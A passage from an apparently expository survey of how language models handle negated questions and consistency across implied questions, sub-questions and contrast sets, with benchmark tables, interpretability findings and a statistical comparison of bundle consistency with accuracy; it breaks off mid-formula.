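Another approach leaves the passage alone and negates the question. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), found that larger GPT-3 models did worse than smaller ones on negated instructions because they treated an instruction and its negation as the same. A much larger test, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), builds 105,048 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", from six existing benchmarks. The negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

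The researchers scored a pair only if the model had answered the original question correctly, because a model that got it wrong can repeat its answer and be right. For example, a model that names Barcelona as the capital of Spain can correctly answer "Barcelona" again when asked which city is not the capital. The answer change rate is the share of scored pairs in which the model gave a different answer to the negated question.

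The table shows this rate averaged over the benchmarks each model was tested on, and separately for the two with reading passages, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds. Llama and OLMo were tested only on the four benchmarks without images.

| Model | Original questions right (%) | Answer changed, average (%) | PhantomWiki (%) | SynthWorlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 66.4 | 35.0 |
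| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 50.4 | 42.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 70.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 63.3 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 26.8 | 32.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 65.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 67.0 | 34.9 |

Gemma 3 27B changed its answer most often, but it still repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the best open model, though neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. Unlike in the GPT-3 result, the larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. When models changed their answer, the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city, 87.2% to 97.8% of the time.

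Models were generally more likely to repeat their original answer to the negated question when they were more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied by model. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what isn't a country's capital is right about Spain but wrong about France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when the original answer was not its favourite, but only 34.2% of the time when it was. Models changed favourite answers less often than other answers in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

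The change rate may slightly overstate how well the models respond to changes in meaning. If a footballer also worked as a coach, a model can switch from one occupation to the other when the question is negated. This counts as a changed answer, even though the new answer is still wrong for the negated question. The researchers excluded questions with several answers from PhantomWiki but describe no such rule for the other sources. They also did not measure how often the models change a correct answer when a question is merely reworded, and some of the changes may come from this instability.

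### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain. Almost any answer would be correct, and a listener would probably suspect a slip of the tongue or a trick. A chat model that answers "Madrid" may be correcting what looks like a typing error, as a helpful person would. The 2022 study similarly speculated that large models treat "not" as a grammatical mistake.

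GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each negated question in the 2026 benchmark was grammatical, even if it sounded unnatural, whether it was unambiguous, and whether the negation applied to the whole of the original question. It rejected 17.1% of the 126,756 candidates, mostly because the negation didn't apply to the whole question. This problem usually came from the word "never", which adds a meaning about time, so "What is never the capital of India?" is not quite the opposite of "What is the capital of India?"

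Three of the researchers then rated 240 questions by the same criteria. All three agreed on grammaticality and ambiguity for at least 98% of the questions, but on the scope of the negation for only 77.1%. The judge matched their majority view of the scope for 84.6% of the questions. GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the models' answers, including its own. The self-grading is less of a concern because its grades agreed closely with human ones on another sample of 240 (a kappa of 0.92).

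The questions are mostly grammatical, but the study has no human answers to them, so it's unclear how many people would respond as the benchmark expects. Still, "Madrid" is the one answer the wording rules out, and a model that suspected a typing error could say so.

The results are also only partly about reading. PopQA and RippleEdits test remembered facts, and GQA and PTR ask about images. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds supply documents about invented people, with questions such as who is (or is not) somebody's father-in-law, but they contribute only 6,508 of the 105,048 pairs. SynthWorlds has 840 pairs, about half of them in the test set, so its figures in the table are rough. Even PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds test only whether a model takes account of a negation in the question, because their documents never change, while CondaQA and the football reports put the negation in the passage.

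### What happens inside the model

The same researchers studied the internal states of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They copied parts of the model's internal state from its run on one question into its run on the negated version, or the reverse, and measured how much the answer changed. The effect of "not" passes first to the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of"). It later reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and shifts the internal state there in much the same direction for every question. Subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

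Three changes then produce the new answer:

- Some attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words, retrieve "Madrid" less strongly.
- Other heads retrieve the category more strongly, in this case cities.
- Certain neurons promote particular favourites within the category, such as "Paris".

The original answer has little influence on which replacement the neurons promote, which explains why a model may repeat that answer when it is also the model's default. Psychologists, by contrast, describe people as retrieving the original meaning and using it to work out what to exclude.

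When a model repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. One head's attention to the words that lead to the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. When the researchers artificially strengthened the changes, Gemma 3 12B abandoned about 42% of its repeated answers, and the other three models abandoned 33% to 46%. A repeated answer therefore doesn't show that the model overlooked the "not". (The finding also suggested a training method that demands a stronger correction when the model is more confident.)

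Two parts of this account are less certain. Subtracting the shift had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B at the main layer tested. The results also did not support the natural explanation for the link with confidence, that models retrieve confident answers more strongly. In all four models, the heads the researchers examined gave no more support to the original answer in failures than in successes.

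*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models process negation internally even when they answer wrongly, but explains the errors differently. It found that attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts that override the correct processing, and that disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy. The October study instead attributed the errors to the correction itself being too weak. Both explanations could be true, since the two groups used different prompts.

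Doan and colleagues' evidence fits a third procedure, in which the model checks whether a statement and a claim describe the same event and, if so, whether both or only one of them is negated. When they swapped the part of Qwen3-8B's internal state that seems to record whether the claim is negated, the answer changed as predicted at least 88.1% of the time in every control condition. However, their models only had to choose among three labels, while answering a negated question requires coming up with a new answer, so models may well use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

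## How is consistency checked between a question and its sub-questions or implications?

The answer to one question can settle the answer to another, even when the two are worded differently. Researchers test whether a model's answers agree with their implications. For example, a model that says a rose is red must also answer "Yes" when asked whether the rose is red. They also test whether a model that answers a complex question can answer its sub-questions. If it can work out in which year a band promoted a certain film, it should be able to say which film that was.

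### Implied questions

Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, used a program to generate implied questions for SQuAD and for VQA, a dataset of questions about images. For VQA, the implied questions can be yes/no questions. If a picture has one bird, the answer to "Is there 1 bird?" and "Are there any birds?" is "Yes", and the answer to "Are there 2 birds?" is "No". One model correctly counted one bird and then got all three questions wrong.

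Every answer in SQuAD is a stretch of the passage, so yes/no questions don't suit it. The program instead joins a question and its gold answer into a statement, parses it, and asks about a different part. "When did Zhenjin die?" with the answer "1285" becomes "Zhenjin died in 1285", which gives the new question "Who died in 1285?" A model that got the date right answered the new question with "Kublai", the name of Zhenjin's father, which appears in the same sentence of the passage. The program can ask about the subject, the direct object, an adjective or a prepositional phrase, and it produced at least one implied question for 73.2% of SQuAD items.

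To check that the implications held, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers only the original question and its answer, without the passage. The workers answered 95% of the implied questions, 97% of them correctly, but attempted only 4% of a control set of other questions about the same passages. This is good evidence that the implications are valid, but workers who hadn't seen the passage couldn't tell whether it supported a second right answer. If the passage mentioned somebody else who died in 1285, a model could name that person and be marked wrong.

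The score is the share of implied questions a model answers correctly, counting only cases where it answered the original question correctly. The models date from 2017 and 2018.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | Subject (%) | Direct object (%) | Adjective (%) | Prepositional phrase (%) | Average consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.9 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 81.3 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
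| R-Net | 79.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 81.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

All four models got more than a quarter of the implied questions wrong, even though any answer that shared a word with the expected one counted as correct. Consistency hardly varied between the models, and the most accurate model was not the most consistent.

Some of these failures may come from unfamiliar kinds of question. Consistency was lowest for direct objects, and about 12% of SQuAD's training questions ask about a direct object, compared with 53% for subjects. The evidence is clearer for the image models. After correctly counting *n* objects, they were right only 22% to 35% of the time when asked whether there were *n* + 1, while guessing would give 50%. Numbers appear in 12.3% of VQA's answers but 0.3% of its questions, so the models had learned to answer with numbers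 but not to handle them in questions.

### The share of implications a model respects

A more general score covers any set of implications, whoever or whatever wrote them. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, treat each question with its answer as a statement that a model accepts or rejects. For example, if a horse's colour is white, then the answer to "Is the horse brown?" is "No". A model violates the implication if it accepts the first statement and rejects the second, here by answering "white" and then "Yes". The score is

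$$\text{implication consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{violated implications}}{\text{all implications}}$$

The general ratio is more lenient than Ribeiro and colleagues' SQuAD score because its denominator includes implications that the model never triggered. Suppose there are 100 implications, and a model gives the first answer in 60 of them and then contradicts it in 15. Ribeiro and colleagues would count only those 60 and score the model at 75%, while the general ratio gives 85%.

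The ratio also does not count contradictions between wrong answers. If the horse is white and a model answers that it is black and also that it is brown, the model has contradicted itself. But the test has an implication only for "white", so it records no violation.

A higher consistency ratio does not necessarily mean better answers. Tascon-Morales and colleagues took yes/no answers from LXMERT, a model for questions about images, and reversed the second answer in each pair that violated an implication. Consistency rose from 76.2% to 87.6%, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.8%. A contradiction shows that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one, so reversing the second answer can leave a pair that is consistent but entirely wrong.

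### A two-hop question and its sub-questions

A two-hop question requires a reader to find one fact and use it to find another. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether models that can answer such questions can also answer the simpler ones they are built from. They used HotpotQA, which supplies the two Wikipedia paragraphs needed along with eight irrelevant ones. In their example, the question is in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. It has two sub-questions:

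1. Which film has Schwarzenegger in that role? (*End of Days*)
2. In what year did the band do a promo for *End of Days*? (1999)

The answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the whole question. One model correctly answered "1999" to both, but answered the first sub-question with *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film.

Compositional consistency means that a model's answer to a complex question fits its answers to the sub-questions. A complex question and its two sub-questions can each be answered right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Tang and colleagues counted these patterns for three models on 1,000 questions whose sub-questions a person had checked. The table gives each pattern's percentage of the 1,000 questions, counting answers that nearly match the gold answer as right.

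| Two-hop question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Type of result | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right at every step | 36.3 | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right answer by a wrong route | 11.9 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right answer by a wrong route | 16.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right answer by a wrong route | 6.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
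| Wrong | Right | Right | Failure to combine | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Plain error | 12.1 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Plain error | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Plain error | 9.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

A plain error is a wrong answer that at least one wrong sub-answer can explain. The most common faulty route to a right answer is to get the film wrong but the year right. Tang and colleagues attribute this to word matching, because the words near the answer in the passage tend to resemble the second half of the question. A model can find "1999" near "Guns N' Roses" without identifying the film, which researchers call disconnected reasoning.

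Word matching does not explain why a model would answer the two-hop question correctly but the second sub-question incorrectly. Both questions have the same answer, and the sub-question is easier because it includes the film's name. Yet DFGN had an F1 of 72.0 on the two-hop questions and only 60.8 on the second sub-questions. It may have done worse on the short questions because they were unlike its training data, so "wrong route" describes a pattern of answers and does not prove how the model reached them.

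### The same answers, four different rates

Published rates for these patterns are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Let $S$ be the share of questions answered correctly at every step, $W$ the share answered correctly by a wrong route, $F$ the share of failures to combine, and $E$ the share of plain errors. The table shows four rates calculated from the counts above.

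| Rate | Formula | DFGN (%) | DecompRC (%) | CogQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that came by a wrong route | $W/(S+W)$ | 49 | 38 | 39 |
| Accuracy when a sub-answer is wrong | $W/(W+E)$ | 58 | 61 | 48 |
| Wrong answers that are failures to combine | $F/(F+E)$ | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Compositionality gap | $F/(S+F)$ | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Tang and colleagues report the first of these rates, though their headline range of 49.8% to 60.4% counts only exact matches with the gold answer as correct. The last rate, the compositionality gap, comes from a 2022 study of GPT-3 by Press and colleagues. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every sub-question correctly.

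These three models nearly always got the two-hop question right when they answered both sub-questions correctly, but they also got about half or more of the two-hop questions right when at least one sub-answer was wrong.

### Two documents in two languages

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, repeated this test with Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. They translated the questions and documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the two documents could be in different languages. They also removed every question that the models could answer without all the necessary documents, which excluded many questions that word matching alone could solve.

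The table compares documents in the same language as the question with documents in a mixture of languages. The top two rows are percentages of correct two-hop answers, and the bottom two are percentages of incorrect ones.

| Pattern | Documents | English | French | Russian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, but only the first sub-question wrong | Same language | 7 | 19 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
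| Right, but only the first sub-question wrong | Mixed | 12 | 23 | 15 | 25 | 33 |
| Failure to combine | Same language | 14 | 16 | 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Failure to combine | Mixed | 11 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Failure to combine facts made up the largest share of wrong answers, 18%, when everything was in Chinese. Mixing languages lowered this share for every question language except Russian. This doesn't mean that the model combines facts better across languages, because the share also falls when other errors become more common. With mixed-language documents, the model more often answered Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions in the wrong language.

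In English, Gemma reached 12% of its right answers by a wrong route of some kind, compared with 38% to 49% for the three models that Tang and colleagues tested. Some of that improvement must come from removing the easier questions and the irrelevant paragraphs.

Meng and colleagues also measured how much each document contributed to the right answers by deleting words and seeing how the probability of the answer changed. Even when Gemma had failed the first sub-question, the document that answers it accounted for at least a third of the total effect. The model seemed to use the document that names the film even though it couldn't name the film when asked, so such cases may not all be shortcuts.

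The failures to combine the sub-answers may also be overstated. The model's average F1 on these cases rose from 7.2 to 39.8 when the prompt included both sub-questions and its own answers to them. But the answer to the second sub-question is the final answer, so copying it should have scored far higher. Some of the remaining failures are probably correct answers in different words or another language, which F1 counts as wrong.

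### The compositionality gap without passages

Recent measurements of the compositionality gap mostly test whether models can combine remembered facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) used short prompts with ten examples followed by a new input. For example, a model might have to give the year a book's author was born from the title alone. The figures below cover four tasks, including one in arithmetic, with 100 examples each.

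| Models | Comparison | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion → 405 billion parameters | 72 → 39 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion → 32 billion parameters | 74 → 49 |
| DeepSeek | V3 → R1, which reasons before answering | 41 → 31 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 49 → 18 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Reasoning helped o4-mini the most, although OpenAI does not publish enough about that model to show why. These gaps are much larger than the 8% to 10% calculated from Tang and colleagues' counts, partly because a passage supplied the facts in Tang's tests and partly because the models here also had to infer the task from examples in the prompt.

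Very small models show the gap even with ordinary questions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered at least 19 of 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions, but only 11 or 12 of the combined ones. They typically stopped a step early, answering "Denmark", for example, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Rewording the combined questions raised one model's score from 12 to 14, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable with only 20 questions.

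A model does not always use the intermediate fact to reach the right answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions it answered correctly. When it had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in its internal states before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model seems to have associated the film directly with the year, which would let it answer the two-hop question correctly even if it could not name the director.

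### Does the model know the parts?

A model may answer a sub-question correctly by luck, or may fail when the question is reworded, but the compositionality gap counts any correct answer as knowledge of the fact. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a compositional failure only if the model answers correctly about each fact in several wordings and gets each sub-question right on its own. Its 390 questions concern dates and the order of events, and each requires between 2 and 11 facts.

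Without the check on wordings, the failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Of the cases that a looser test would have included, 15% to 44% involved a fact the model did not reliably know. The usual measure therefore overstates the gap, but most of the failures remain with the check in place.

Models that knew the facts about equally well differed greatly in how often they failed to combine two of them. Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 cases, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes 3 failed 9 of 19. When the task required combining six facts, all four models that passed the checks often enough to be scored failed at least two thirds of the time. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut failures to between a fifth and a third of their previous level. Much of the problem therefore came from having to answer immediately.

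Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about invented people, places and numbers, with the facts given in the prompt, which makes the task closer to reading comprehension. The model answered every sub-question correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and the paper reports a failure rate of 88.9% on those 36. That doesn't match the paper's rates for the separate groups of questions, which imply 28 failures in 36, or 78%. Both figures are very high, but they come from one small model and 36 questions.

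*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found a similar weakness by checking the reasoning that models write out. Even large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes took the right number of steps but got part of the reasoning wrong.

### Substituting the model's own answer

All the tests so far insert the gold answer to the first sub-question into the second. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, insert the model's own answer instead. To test a model on (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they first ask for 2 × 3. If the model answers 6, they ask for 6 + (6 / 2) and compare the result with the model's answer to the original expression. The model is consistent if it answered 2 × 3 correctly and its two final answers match, even if both are wrong.

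If the model got the part wrong but the final answers match, Chen and colleagues count it as inconsistent. For example, a model that answers 7 for 2 × 3 should not get the same total for 7 + 3 as for the original expression. If the model got the part wrong and the final answers differ, they leave the case out because it doesn't show whether the model is consistent.

GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, had the highest consistency rates of the models tested, but they were consistent less than half the time on arithmetic. In 90% of the inconsistent cases, the model got the part right but then gave a different final answer. The expressions included numbers up to 999 and could be nested five deep, which is hard for a model that must answer at once. On a second task, turning questions about US geography into database queries, consistency rates were below 65%. These rates are upper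 bounds, because the researchers checked only whether the query for a part appeared within the query for the whole.

Neither task involves a passage, and the method is hard to apply to reading comprehension. If a model answers "*True Lies*" to the first sub-question about Guns N' Roses, the next question becomes when the band did a promo for *True Lies*, and the paragraphs don't contain the answer. Using the gold answer in the next question tests each step separately, while using the model's own answer tests whether the steps fit together.

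*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar substitution to 1,433 factual questions, again without passages. For example, a model first directly answers "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" Then it lists the founding members, names the capitals of the countries on its list, and picks the northernmost. The researchers checked every set of steps by hand, so faulty steps can't be the cause when the two answers disagree.

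Among nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the most accurate one's direct and step-by-step answers agreed only 59.7% of the time on MuSiQue, a difficult multi-hop dataset. Splitting up the questions helped weaker models but not the strongest. Qwen2.5-72B gained 26.8 points of accuracy on one dataset when it saw all the steps at once, while GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points on MuSiQue when it answered them one at a time. A model answering one step at a time never sees the whole question, so it can't use the rest of it to notice an early mistake.

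Madhwal and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a warning that the direct answer is wrong. Among correct direct answers, they measure the ratio of those that agree with the step-by-step answer to those that don't, which exceeded 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model whose two answers always matched would have an infinite ratio however often it was wrong. Better support comes from their comparison of error-detection methods, where disagreement beat the standard methods when scored on how many flagged answers were wrong and how many wrong answers were flagged.

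### Graphs of sub-questions

*Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (Gandhi, Gul and colleagues, 2022) breaks 2.3 million questions about videos into graphs, with an average of 11.5 sub-questions each. For example, the question of whether a phone is the first thing a person touches after taking a picture breaks down into simpler questions, such as what the person touches, and then into basic ones, such as whether there is a phone. The benchmark, AGQA-Decomp, has 13 rules for composing questions from simpler ones.

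It also has ten rules for finding contradictions without gold answers. If a model answers that the person is touching something, it must also answer that a person exists. If it answers that the person was in front of the doorway before the book, it must answer "Yes" when asked whether the doorway came first and "No" when asked the same about the book. Unlike the implications in the horse example, these rules apply whether or not the model's answer is correct. Internal consistency is the share of these checks the model passes, averaged over the rules so that common ones don't dominate.

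| Model | Accuracy when the sub-answers are all right (%) | Accuracy when a sub-answer is wrong (%) | Internal consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRN | 74.6 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| HME | 49.3 | 25.3 | 54.3 |
| PSAC | 61.0 | 36.7 | 48.3 |

The first score is 100% minus the compositionality gap, so HME's gap was about 51%. These models predate 2022 and also performed at or below chance on many basic questions, such as whether an object was present. On questions that offered two options, they passed 0.7% to 12.2% of the consistency checks.

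HME had the best internal consistency but the worst accuracy on questions whose sub-questions it had answered correctly. On questions about whether a relationship exists, it was right 99.1% of the time when the correct answer was "No" and 3.3% when it was "Yes". A model that nearly always answers "No" seldom contradicts itself, because most of the rules apply only after a "Yes". For all three models, internal consistency tended to be lower on graphs where accuracy was higher, with correlations from −0.21 to −0.53. Checking for contradictions without gold answers is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

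People agreed with 84.4% of the gold answers in a sample, so about one in six may be faulty. Faulty gold answers affect the two accuracy columns but not internal consistency.

### Editing the steps to make new questions

Sub-questions can also serve as raw material for contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues' experts wrote by hand. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, trained one model to split a question into numbered steps and another to turn steps back into a question. In between, a program edits the steps. The question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" has three steps:

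1. When was Hughes-Donahue Gallery founded?
2. When was Art Euphoric founded?
3. Which is the first of #1 and #2?

If the program changes step 3 to the difference between #1 and #2, the new question is how many years after the first gallery the second one opened. Other edits swap "highest" for "lowest", a sum for a difference, or "both" for "neither". The program can also delete a step or add one that compares a numerical answer with another number, as in "Is it higher than 2?"

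For some edits, the program can work out the new question's answer from the old answer. For example, if the old question was which of two singers is younger, the answer to "which is older" is the other singer. Otherwise, a reading-comprehension model answers the steps one by one, and its mistakes become gold answers. The model produced 61.8% of the answers for HotpotQA but only 5.8% of those for DROP. Crowd workers judged at least 85% of the sampled questions valid on each dataset. The share judged valid varied by edit, from 97% for added comparisons on DROP to 55% for changes to the last step.

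Sometimes the program can't find the answer but can rule some answers out. If the original question asks how many more people speak Hindi than Kannada, and the new one asks for the total, the total can't be smaller than the difference. Geva and colleagues call such limits constraints. Their other constraints require the new answer to be no larger than the original answer, to be a number, or to be "Yes" or "No".

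Geva and colleagues trained each model on the dataset used to evaluate it. They measured bundle consistency, including the original question in the bundle and counting an answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.8. A stricter version also requires the model to respect the constraints. IIRC, the third dataset in the table, has questions that need information from outside the main passage.

| Dataset | Model | F1, original questions | F1, generated questions | Consistency (%) | Consistency with constraints (%) |
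|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | TASE | 83.5 | 54.8 | 35.7 | 33.7 |
| DROP | UnifiedQA | 33.9 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| HotpotQA | READER | 82.2 | 49.9 | 43.1 | 43.0 |
| IIRC | TASE | 69.9 | 33.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| IIRC | UnifiedQA | 50.2 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 28.5 |

The consistency scores of TASE and UnifiedQA on DROP are not comparable. About 92% of the generated DROP questions are added comparisons with yes/no answers, and TASE was not tested on these because DROP has no yes/no questions to train on. TASE was therefore scored on much smaller bundles than UnifiedQA, whose bundles had 11 items on average.

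Faulty questions explain only a small part of the fall in F1. READER scored 82.2 on the original HotpotQA questions, 58.1 on edited questions that crowd workers had approved, and 54.5 on a similar mix of unchecked ones. Much of the fall came from the change of question type. READER lost 80 to 90 points on the yes/no questions that two of the edits created.

The constraints lowered consistency by at most two points, but they revealed that the version of UnifiedQA without extra training on DROP tended to predict small numbers. As a result, it respected 83% of the constraints that set an upper limit on the answer but only 67% of those that set a lower limit.

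TASE's performance on DROP fell most, by almost 50 points, when the program deleted a step. The resulting questions are simpler than the originals because they ask for an intermediate result or leave out a condition. UnifiedQA did at least as well on these questions as on the originals. READER also scored highly on the ones made from HotpotQA, possibly because that dataset's training data include some one-step questions.

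## How much consistency should a model's accuracy lead us to expect?

UnifiedQA-v2-3B got 73% of CondaQA's items right but passed only 42% of its bundles. This gap alone doesn't show a serious failure of consistency. One mistake fails a whole bundle, so any model that makes mistakes will usually fail a larger share of bundles than of items. It is more useful to compare a model's bundle consistency with the figure we would expect from its accuracy alone.

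### Independent errors

Suppose a model gets each item right with probability $A$, and a mistake on one item makes a mistake on the others neither more nor less likely. It then passes a bundle of $k$ items with probability

$$A^k$$

The table shows this in percent.

| Accuracy | Bundles of 2 | Bundles of 4 | Bundles of 6 | Bundles of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 80 | 64 | 41 | 26 | 11 |
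| 90 | 81 | 66 | 53 | 35 |
| 95 | 90 | 81 | 74 | 60 |

A model needs 71% accuracy to pass half its two-item bundles and 93% to pass half its ten-item bundles. Adding items to the bundles lowers the score even if the model and the difficulty of the items stay the same.

CondaQA's bundles have four items, so the prediction is accuracy to the fourth power.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency predicted by independent errors (%) | Observed consistency (%) |
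|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 47.75 | 5.2 | 1.35 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 52.42 | 7.6 | 5.22 |
| InstructGPT, chain of thought | 66.28 | 19.3 | 27.28 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA | 73.26 | 28.8 | 42.18 |
| People | 91.94 | 71.5 | 81.58 |

UnifiedQA-v2-3B and people were both well above the consistency that their accuracy would predict if errors were independent. Under the same assumption, the 19-point gap between them in accuracy would produce a 43-point gap in consistency, and the actual gap was 39 points. So the consistency gap alone doesn't show that the model is worse than people in some way that accuracy misses.

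This comparison is imperfect because accuracy also covers the 1,632 test items outside complete bundles, which are probably a little harder. If UnifiedQA-v2-3B got 65% of those right, its accuracy on the bundles would be 75.7% and the predicted consistency would rise to 32.8%. The prediction would reach 42.18% only if the model's accuracy on the 1,632 items were about 48%, no better than always answering "No". Johnson and Marasović trained the same model, and the percentages they report fit accuracy and consistency both being computed on the same 196 bundles. Accuracy was 75.64%, which gives a predicted consistency of 32.7%, but the model's actual consistency was 44.39%. The difference in items therefore explains only a small part of the surplus.

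### What correlated errors mean

Consistency above what independent errors would produce means that the errors are positively correlated, so the model's mistakes cluster in some bundles and leave others entirely correct. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows the same pattern among nine language models that judged the same items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, although independent errors would have made all nine wrong on less than one item. The paper estimates that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges.

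On CondaQA, most of the correlation comes from the paraphrases. The prediction for a pair of versions is the accuracy on one multiplied by the accuracy on the other, and the pair's consistency can't exceed the lower of the two. For UnifiedQA-v2-3B this gives:

| Pair | Predicted consistency (%) | Observed consistency (%) | Highest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase edit | 56.1 | 72.80 | 74.2 |
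| Original and scope edit | 52.4 | 55.68 | 69.4 |
| Original and affirmative edit | 54.0 | 57.22 | 71.4 |

The model almost always got an original and its paraphrase both right or both wrong, so the two count for little more than one item. Multiplying the observed paraphrase score by the accuracies on the other two versions raises the four-item prediction from 28% to 36%, more than halfway to the observed 42%. The scope and affirmative pairs score only about three points above their predictions, and that gap would nearly disappear if the model were two points more accurate on the items in complete bundles.

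Positively correlated errors are therefore not always a sign of understanding. A model that gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a question will have strongly correlated errors, whatever the reason for its answer. Errors are also correlated when some passages are harder than others. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, expect this correlation in any test with several questions per passage.

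If a model's consistency is lower than its accuracy predicts, its errors are negatively correlated, meaning that being right on one question makes it more likely to be wrong on another. A model that always answers "No" shows this pattern on CondaQA, because most scope and affirmative edits change the gold answer. A low consistency score is stronger evidence against a model when it is also below the prediction.

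On the BoolQ contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, RoBERTa answered 86.1% of the original questions and 71.1% of the edited ones correctly. The average bundle has one original and 4.8 edits, so independent errors would give a consistency of about 17%, or somewhat more because the bundles vary in size. The observed consistency was 59.0%, much higher than the model's accuracy alone would predict.

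### Counting the ways to place the correct answers

The formula $A^k$ gives only an average, and a real score could be a few points higher or lower by chance. Relative consistency, which Johnson and Marasović introduced in 2023, accounts for this variation. It holds the number of correct answers fixed, considers every way of distributing them over the items, and finds the share of these arrangements that are no more consistent than the model's own.

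Take $n$ bundles of two items, of which the model answers $a$ of the $2n$ items correctly and passes $c$ bundles. Each passed bundle uses up two correct answers, so $c$ is at most $a/2$, rounded down. For the minimum, spread the errors as widely as possible. There are $2n - a$ errors, and each can spoil at most one bundle, so at least $n - (2n - a) = a - n$ bundles survive. Therefore

$$\max(0,\ a - n) \le c \le \left\lfloor \frac{a}{2} \right\rfloor$$

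Next, count the arrangements that give exactly $c$ consistent pairs:

$$m(c, a) = \binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose the $c$ pairs with both answers correct. The remaining $a - 2c$ correct answers must be in different pairs, since two in the same pair would make it consistent. The second factor counts the ways to choose those pairs, and the third counts the ways to choose which answer in each is correct.

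In total there are $\binom{2n}{a}$ ways to choose which items are right, so the score is

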